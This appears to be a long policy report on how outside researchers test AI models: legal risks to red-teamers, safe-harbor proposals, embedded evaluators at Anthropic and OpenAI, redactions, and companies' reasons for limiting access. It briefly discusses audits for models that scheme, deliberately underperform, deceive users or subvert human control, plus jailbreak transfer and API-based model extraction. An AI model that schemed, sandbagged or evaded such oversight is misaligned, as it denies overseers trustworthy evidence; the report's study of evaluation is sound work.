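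The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent companies from suing. It also defines such research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a chatbot that encourages self-harm has a serious fault but probably not a security flaw. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

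The copyright risk comes from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so a company might argue that a researcher who bypasses a login or a filter has broken this rule. The US Copyright Office recommends exemptions every three years, and in the 2024 round researchers asked for one covering "trustworthiness" research on AI, including tests for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output.

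Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the proposed exemption for AI security research from section 1201 of the DMCA. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she reasoned that the researchers' problems "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201, and that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with them. An official at the office stressed in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that this was not a judgment on the research itself, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all of Perlmutter's recommendations.

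The refusal did limited damage. If a company sued a researcher under section 1201, the researcher could cite Perlmutter's reasoning as evidence that the section was never the obstacle to research, although that reasoning would not bind a court. An exemption also would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account, because it only removes liability under that section.

Researchers who look for conventional security flaws do have an exemption. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the law of security research, warned that supporters had to petition by August 24 to keep it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports that the office intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine more closely. The office has sorted the requests for new exemptions into ten classes, with the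 first comments due on December 7, 2026. The resulting exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so if none of the ten classes covers AI research, a new exemption for it could not begin until October 2030.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas against nonprofits

A company can also make research expensive without winning a case. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X alleged, among other things, that the center had broken its terms by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the center for its speech, and X appealed. The center had meanwhile paid for its defense. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue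 them.

Social media researchers can often examine public posts without an account, but testers of closed AI models need one, and nobody else can see the replies they get. Longpre and colleagues argue that this gives AI companies more control over research than social media companies ever had.

No AI company is publicly known to have brought a comparable suit against a safety tester. In 2024, when OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright case, it accused the newspaper of having "hacked" ChatGPT to make it reproduce articles. The Times was already suing OpenAI, so the accusation is weak evidence of how the company would treat a university, but the technique was much the same as the one researchers use to test how much a model has memorized.

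In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. It said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind their campaigns. Encode, a small group that lobbies for AI laws, said the demands also covered its work on a California AI safety bill. These were advocacy groups, and OpenAI was not responding to tests of its models. But a group can be subpoenaed without having done anything wrong, and a small evaluation group could receive a subpoena for its transcripts, drafts and correspondence. It would need a lawyer even if it objected successfully. Universities usually have lawyers on staff, so this risk falls mainly on independent researchers and small nonprofits.

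### Testing for child abuse images

In the cases so far, a company could remove most of the risk by giving permission. Permission isn't enough for tests of whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children, because making or possessing the images is a crime. These tests matter because offenders use ordinary image generators to make them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from about 13 the year before.

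A tester who used the usual method to measure how often an image generator produces child sexual abuse material would break the law. If the generator produces it for one prompt in 1,000, a test with 30,000 prompts would produce about 30 illegal images. US federal law covers computer-generated images that look real. It has no general defense for good intentions, and its narrow defense for possession applies only to people who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them. Longpre and colleagues conclude that protection from prosecution might have to come from a statute, since a company can promise only that it won't sue.

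American testers have to use indirect tests of whether a model will make sexual images of children. They can check whether a filter blocks the request before the generator makes anything, but they need the company's help to do so safely. They can also test separately whether a model makes sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children. A model that does both may be able to combine them, but these tests don't show how often its safeguards would fail. The digital fingerprints that David Thiel used to search LAION-5B would not help, because they match only known images and a generator makes new ones.

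The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) states that the law blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce such material, or exposed them to significant legal risk. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. Under a new UK scheme, a minister can authorize people or organizations to run these tests, which gives them a defense against the relevant criminal charges. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of people who have not consented.

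Authorization can come with conditions, and the minister can change, suspend or withdraw it. Testers may have to pay fees to cover the government's costs, and those who break the conditions could face a criminal fine. Greenberg reported in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that technology companies and child safety charities would be able to test models before release. Kerry Smith, head of the Internet Watch Foundation, said this "could be a vital step".

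The Crime and Policing Act passed on April 29, 2026, but it does not authorize anyone by itself. Ministers must first make detailed regulations, and Parliament must approve them. Only some parts of the Act took effect on June 29, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Act also makes it an offense to make or possess an AI model adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still listed that offense as not in force. Once it is in force, a researcher who fine-tunes an open image model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed could commit a crime even without producing any images. The Act provides a defense for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, but the accused has to prove it.

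The UK scheme is still considerably better than the American position, where well-meaning testers can't apply to anyone for similar protection. The scheme's main weakness for independent research is that the government chooses the testers. The regulations will determine whether a university team could qualify. Authorization also doesn't oblige a company to cooperate, so a charity with the minister's approval could still lose its account for breaking the company's terms.

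### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbor). In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

| | What the company promises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Legal safe harbor | To make no claims under the computer-misuse or anti-circumvention laws; to waive terms that would forbid the research; to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues | Protection from prosecution |
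| Technical safe harbor | To make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts; to have outsiders review research proposals promptly; to hear appeals and restore accounts it suspended wrongly | Deeper access to the model, or money to pay for queries |

In return, researchers would test only systems the company's policy covers, avoid harming users, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, to give the company time to fix the problem. If they came across someone's private data, they would stop, report it, and delete their copies.

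Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research in 2024, but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher who embarrassed either company would have had to trust it to judge fairly. Longpre and colleagues want standards that a researcher could point to in court.

They suggest two ways to protect accounts. A university or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance and give them access under its own API keys, so that the company could trace any misuse to the organization that vouched for them. Meta's partnership with academics to study its social media data worked similarly, with the University of Michigan as intermediary. Approval in advance protects a study from interruption, but a company could choose only friendly partners. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as it does now but offer an appeal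 with published criteria, ideally with independent reviewers. Anyone could appeal, but a researcher might lose weeks of work while waiting.

A follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), addresses how flaws are reported. It proposes a standard report form with the details companies need to reproduce a problem, and disclosure programs that cover harmful behavior as well as security flaws. It also proposes a shared system for sending reports to every company that a flaw might affect. Jailbreaks developed on open-weight models can also work on closed ones, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak only to the open model's developer may leave ChatGPT and Claude exposed.

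### Would bad actors pose as researchers?

As with exemptions from filters, criminals could claim to be researchers to get a safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection under a legal safe harbor depends on a person's conduct, whatever they claim to be. Someone who uses a model to write malware and then attacks a hospital has not reported a flaw, respected other people's data or avoided harm, so the safe harbor would not cover them. A court or reviewer could establish this afterwards from what the person did.

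That is a good answer for lawsuits, which come after the fact. It is less convincing for decisions about accounts, because a company that waits to see what a user does with dangerous information may act too late. A company that bans 11.4 million accounts in six months, or about 63,000 a day, also can't investigate each user's motives first. These are reasons to approve researchers in advance. A computer can check an account against a list of approved researchers almost instantly, and to get on the list, a criminal would have to deceive a university or nonprofit that could lose its own access.

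Appeals carry even less risk, because the company can suspend an account before investigating. An attacker who appeals gains nothing unless the reviewers make a mistake. Neither arrangement requires a company to switch off its filters, so an attacker mistaken for a researcher would face the same safeguards as any other customer. The objection is much stronger against giving researchers models without safeguards, which is a separate request.

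### What companies have adopted

OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and, in direct response, extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Other companies have had parts of the proposed arrangement for different reasons.

| Company | Protections on record | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbor for security research and some safety research (2024); appeals (2024) | Which safety tests count, according to Longpre and colleagues |
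| Anthropic | Safe harbor for security research (2024); payment for reports of jailbreaks; appeals (2026) | In 2024 it kept sole discretion to judge good faith |
| Meta | Safe harbor for security research (2024) | In 2024 it also kept sole discretion, and Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process |
| Google | Rewards for reporting security flaws, and some explanation of how it enforces its policy (2024) | Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process |

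In February 2025, Stanford HAI still judged that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre have also asked the US government to act. Their paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) points out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research.

The legal half of the proposal now has a standard text that any company can adopt, the "Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor," which HackerOne (2026) published in January. According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does. They can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so testers can look for one before testing. The promise applies to authorized research, so testers also have to check what each company has authorized.

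## What do evaluators working with the companies see, and what may they publish?

A few organizations test AI models by agreement with the companies that make them. These evaluators can examine a model before its release, read its full reasoning and sometimes question the people who trained it. In return, they accept limits on what they publish. Until recently, most of this work was pre-deployment testing, done in the weeks or days before a release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began bringing some evaluators into their offices.

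### Testing before a release

In a survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies which outsiders, if any, had tested their models before release. For its o3 model, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Pattern Labs, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against the people who build or use them. These testers received early checkpoints (copies saved partway through development) and then the final launch candidates.

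An early checkpoint leaves more time for testing, but the company keeps training the model, so the released version may behave differently. A launch candidate is close to what the public will get, but by then the company probably has a release date in mind. Sato, who worked on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, said METR gave OpenAI an interim report on August 1, 2025. GPT-5 came out six days later. Outsiders had only about a week with each of two Anthropic Claude models that year.

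Some testers get access that ordinary users don't. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers checking GPT-5's hacking and biology skills received versions with and without safeguards. Several other groups could read the model's reasoning directly, which helps them notice when it deliberately underperforms. When testers needed it, OpenAI also agreed not to store their queries.

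OpenAI itself tested whether an attacker could make its open-weight model gpt-oss dangerous by fine-tuning it, an experiment that few outsiders have the equipment to run. It asked outsiders to review the method and results over several weeks, adopted some of their recommendations, and gave reasons for rejecting others. Reviews like this cost much less than independent tests, but the reviewers have to rely on data that the company produced.

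OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with testers. Testers can use their results in research if the use is not commercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval. The contracts define "confidential" very broadly, covering unreleased models, everything those models write, and the terms of the contract itself. Under these terms, a tester would need OpenAI's permission to publish anything a model did if the model is never released, and to tell readers what the contract forbids.

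OpenAI says that it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, offers to pay all its assessors, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline the money. For GPT-5, the review seems to have done little harm. Sato listed what METR had removed: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and some context about the interim report. These removals did not affect METR's conclusions.

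Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, which compared the model with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models. But a test timed to a release comes too late if employees have already used the model for months, and it may never happen if the company does not release the model.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed companies on its own schedule. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved what it could disclose. Companies could withdraw without this being made public, so readers can't tell whether any others started and dropped out.

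### Evaluators in the office

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on September 12, and both companies then had to decide what "employee-like access" meant.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had started work under these terms. METR's team has six people, and Anthropic supplies their computers and workspace. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reported that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic can't veto METR's risk assessments but can require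 the removal of some sensitive information. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture, both with less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with four organizations.

| Evaluator and host | Task | People and time | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
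|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the risks of Anthropic's models | Six people, since October | Internal tools and systems, with few limits | Its risk assessments, after redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | Two reports, after redactions |
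| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests missed | One very large training run, with a second assessment planned | Checkpoints, and records of training, testing and monitoring | Its findings, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | A report on released models only, after redactions |
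| Goodfire at OpenAI | Use the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals | Lessons as the work proceeds |

Goodfire's access is deeper than any Charnock and colleagues could find in January, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The reported refusal supports Goodfire's independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI is in an awkward position to criticize it.

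The other three OpenAI projects are closer to audits. Apollo Research will examine four claims in two stages: that training didn't reward models for subverting human control, that tough tests don't bring out such behavior, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that Apollo and OpenAI have already worked together on training meant to prevent scheming and on how models respond when they know someone is testing them. Apollo therefore knows OpenAI's systems better than most outsiders, but it would also be assessing methods it helped to study.

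METR can set its own priorities within the training run the two sides agreed on. It can sample from the checkpoints and run its own experiments, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not do with the model behind most of the attack.

### What the terms allow

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI has to approve individual Transluce staff members and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides each request. If they disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee.

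The biggest restriction concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will study at least one of them but can't publish results about it. If Transluce found that the internal model deceived its users twice as often as the public one, the committee would learn this because it receives the complete findings, but the public would see only the public model's result. Accurate published results could therefore mislead readers who assume they describe more than the released models.

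Apollo's restriction is different. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. For example, if an engineer mentions that the team skipped a test before using a model internally, Apollo needs a record of the omission or OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. There is a fair reason for the rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But omissions are hard to document, and interviews are often most useful for learning about them.

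If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but not simply because the finding is unfavorable. Since almost everything an evaluator sees inside OpenAI is confidential, OpenAI can usually request the removal of an unfavorable fact on the grounds of confidentiality. Apollo's right to describe the effect of each removal therefore protects it more than OpenAI's promise not to request removals because a finding is unfavorable.

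Transluce has a similar right, and will publish which access it requested and which OpenAI declined to give. This is a clear improvement on the contract excerpts of 2025, which made even the terms confidential.

OpenAI also wants time to act on findings before they become public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that this was one of seven principles OpenAI had drawn up for outside assessors. Such delays are normal for security flaws, but the argument for them is much weaker when the finding is that a company's own tests are poor, because an attacker could do little with that information.

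The payment arrangements are fairly strict. Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI, which pays only for computing, equipment and workspace. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

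Rules on shareholdings and fees do not cover friendships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI companies increasingly use AI to build better AI. If this makes progress much faster, safety work and regulation may not keep up. A company's own records are the best evidence of whether AI is speeding up progress this much. METR studied those records at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later.

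METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the team saw employee surveys and results for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems. Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access in October.

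METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| How METR calculated the rate | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
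|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main method | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Choosing between these explanations depends partly on knowing how Anthropic trained and tested its models.

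METR also guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. By that estimate, if the rate of progress had doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The private data also let METR check one of Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just under 2 in the private version of the same report. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the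 private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

Anthropic's public sentence was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, and also considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version could not have compared it with the private one, and this comparison is the best argument in the case for giving evaluators private documents.

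### What readers can do with a redacted report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR was about as open about the cuts as its agreement allowed. It stated their extent at the start and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They can also reject part of the argument using the published evidence, for instance if they decide that the comparison with other developers' models deserves more weight.

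They can't do this with the evidence that METR considered most important. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because readers need to see such evidence to know whether they would have reached the same conclusion. If the hidden evidence were a single clear number, they could reasonably take METR's word for it.

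A simple calculation shows the limit. Suppose a reader starts out 50 percent sure that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and thinks METR would report a doubling 80 percent of the time if it were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. After reading METR's verdict, the reader should be

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 percent

sure. The redacted evidence might justify 60 percent or 99 percent, but the reader has no way to tell. Their confidence depends on their trust in METR, however strong or weak the evidence was.

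Evaluators' findings also lose their qualifications when others repeat them. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that it's unclear how well it applies to more complicated real-world work.

Cotra had argued in September for a higher standard, under which outside scientists would have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, and could otherwise read the evidence and form their own views. She thought the report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this, and that a careful reader's interpretation of it would be about as good as her own. Six weeks later, METR published an assessment that careful readers plainly could not interpret as well as its evaluators could. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has argued more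 generally that access is not evidence.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 seeking the missing evidence. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 to provide the full report (White, 2026). She repeated that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

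Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but saw no reason why the committee couldn't read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. His distinction is a good one, because Anthropic's stated reason is about competitors, and they would not be helped by a report the committee kept secret. A committee of politicians might not be able to keep it secret, but White doesn't discuss that in the letter.

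### How independent is a guest?

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's program falls far short of what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Critics object to the projects' narrow scope and to rules that let evaluators talk only to approved contacts and bar them from the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

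The last two complaints matter because an evaluator can only request a document if they know it exists. Employees find out about problems by overhearing them, or by reading a colleague's complaint in a channel they joined for another reason. The Hugging Face investigators discovered how much they were missing only because they had a message board to compare the transcripts with. An evaluator who sees only what the company selects often has nothing to compare it with.

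OpenAI describes the program as a first phase and says it meets the company's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Transluce expects a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the two sides haven't settled the details. At a conference on the day of the announcement, Altman said that outside opinions on safety would become "increasingly important and valuable." Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met the Accord but clearly hasn't met Altman's own pledge. He still welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary and the evaluators are credible. That seems right, as long as nobody describes the evaluators' access as employee-level.

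Gyges (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and it applies to both companies. He argues that METR is too small and too socially close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. He writes that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Amodei's comparison with banking is weakest on authority, because a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their conclusions.

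METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to the companies. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* acknowledges that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying non-public evidence out of its report.

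Anthropic responded to this criticism by giving METR more access, the opposite of what one would fear from Gyges's argument. But this is one case, at a company that was publicly calling for more outside scrutiny, and it doesn't show what would happen if METR found something that could prevent an Anthropic product launch. The criticism of METR's authority also still holds, because METR could do nothing about the November redactions except describe them.

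Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three researchers amid accusations that they had shared information with METR, and the dismissals are in dispute. Whether or not the accusations are true, other employees may now hesitate to volunteer information to evaluators, even in approved conversations. Companies could reduce this hesitation by telling staff in writing what they may discuss and promising not to punish them for it.

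The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed in September, calls for full editorial control. The OpenAI pilots are a compromise by that standard. Transluce controls its report apart from the redactions and the ban on results about internal models, but these exceptions cover the material that OpenAI has most reason to worry about.

### Government testers

Government institutes have some advantages over private evaluators. They don't need a company's money, they can use secret intelligence about real attackers, and companies have shown them details of safeguards that few others have seen. But the British and American institutes have mostly tested models by voluntary agreement, so they too depend on companies to invite them.

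The UK AI Security Institute also depends on foreign companies, since the leading developers are American. According to press reports, the US government asked for new models to go through American testing before the British institute received them. An ally might see this as a sensible precaution for models with serious hacking skills, but it could leave the British institute with very little time. If a company allows 20 business days for testing before a launch and the American tests take 15, the British institute has five.

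Answering for the British Foreign Office on December 3, Chris Elmore wrote that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). He also mentioned its strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic. The question was about Anthropic's pause in releasing new models and possible American powers to halt development, so he had no need to explain the order of testing. His answer rules out a complete loss of access, but he did not say which models the institute received, how long it had them, or whether American testers tested them first.

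These details matter more than the general assurance. A government could publish how many days its institute had with each model, and which versions it tested, without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a competitor. Until one does, outsiders will find it hard to judge complaints like the one in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, which the newsletter Transformer published in April.

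### What is left for academics and small nonprofits

The companies have made the new arrangements with a handful of organizations they already knew. Working with secret models takes money and administrative capacity that most research groups lack. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR (2026) describes its confidentiality policy, which has six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

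METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A university department with open seminars and new students every year would find it much harder than METR does to satisfy a company's security team. A doctoral student also can't build a thesis on results that a company may forbid them to publish.

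Academics can still contribute where their expertise is scarce. OpenAI asked specialists to try their own biology scenarios on versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent that would answer any request, and to score how much the model would help a novice. A virologist can do this without running an evaluation organization, but OpenAI decides whom to ask and what to do with the scores.

Most researchers will have to rely on what the embedded evaluators publish. Cotra gives three reasons for evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, two of which concern outsiders directly. Scientists outside the industry have less to gain from speed, so if they can see the evidence and not just the conclusions, they may strike a different balance between speed and safety. A detailed report also makes it easier for them to tell a tough investigation from a friendly one.

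Methods are useful too. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If METR or Apollo publishes a test it developed inside a company, a university can run it on open-weight models and look for mistakes in it, even if the university never sees the model the test was designed for. Companies have less reason to redact a method than a result, though a method may reveal how a company trains its models.

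Transluce plans to list the requests that OpenAI declined, and Apollo will name the questions it couldn't assess. Academics, nonprofits and others could also start from these lists when they negotiate with a company for access or ask a legislator to require it.

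## Which reasons for withholding access are sound, and what can answer them?

An AI company that turns down a researcher's request usually has one or more of five reasons. Someone might steal the model's weights, copy the model by collecting its answers, learn trade secrets, or obtain dangerous information about biology or hacking, and supporting researchers takes money and staff time. Users' privacy is a further reason, but it mainly applies to requests for users' conversations. Each of the five is a good reason to withhold some kinds of access but leaves a lot of research unaffected.

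### Theft and copying

Anyone who steals a model's weights can fine-tune away its safety training and run it without filters, and the company can't take the weights back. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that national security is now a reason to guard weights, along with the cost of training. The risk comes from giving outsiders a copy of the weights or a login to the machines that store them, which isn't necessary for research that needs only ordinary queries, documents or interviews.

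Meta took this risk in February 2023, when it let approved researchers download its LLaMA model. A full copy soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). The leak is a good argument against sending weights to researchers, but not against letting them run experiments on weights that stay with the company. Hurel and colleagues looked for security incidents relevant to outside evaluators. They describe no case of a closed model's weights being stolen through an evaluator, but warn that companies disclose few incidents.

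The companies' own defenses have gaps too. Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of 5 on a RAND Corporation scale for protecting weights (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. This is a reason to give as few people and machines as possible access to the weights, but a government's hackers can attack the company directly whether or not it admits researchers.

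A competitor can also copy many of a model's abilities without the weights by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused China-based companies of distilling American models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at six and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

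Distillation requires only black-box access, which companies sell to the public, so refusing a university team an account would do little to prevent it. Copying usually takes far more queries than research does. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 500 times as many as a test with 30,000 short questions would need. But it attributed only about 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, so volume doesn't always reveal copying. For a university that identifies itself, a limit on queries and a contract that forbids training on the answers should deal with most of the risk.

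The argument about copying is stronger for grey-box access, because output probabilities and full written reasoning give someone copying a model more information per query. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used probabilities from OpenAI's API to recover the final layer of two small models for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder. One layer is a small part of a model, but the experiment shows that a company can reasonably be more careful with probabilities than with plain text.

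### Trade secrets and staff time

The risk to trade secrets comes mostly from outside-the-box access, especially access to training methods, source code and the composition of the training data. A competitor with this information could skip many failed experiments. Hurel and colleagues note that US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing details of the hardware and software in the company's AI supercomputing centers. The case shows that such secrets are worth stealing, but because he was an insider, it isn't evidence that outside researchers steal them.

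Companies can fairly withhold a training recipe from most people. They have a much weaker case for withholding incident reports, counts of dangerous replies, or evidence that staff skipped a test. Disclosing these might embarrass a company but would rarely help a competitor build a better model.

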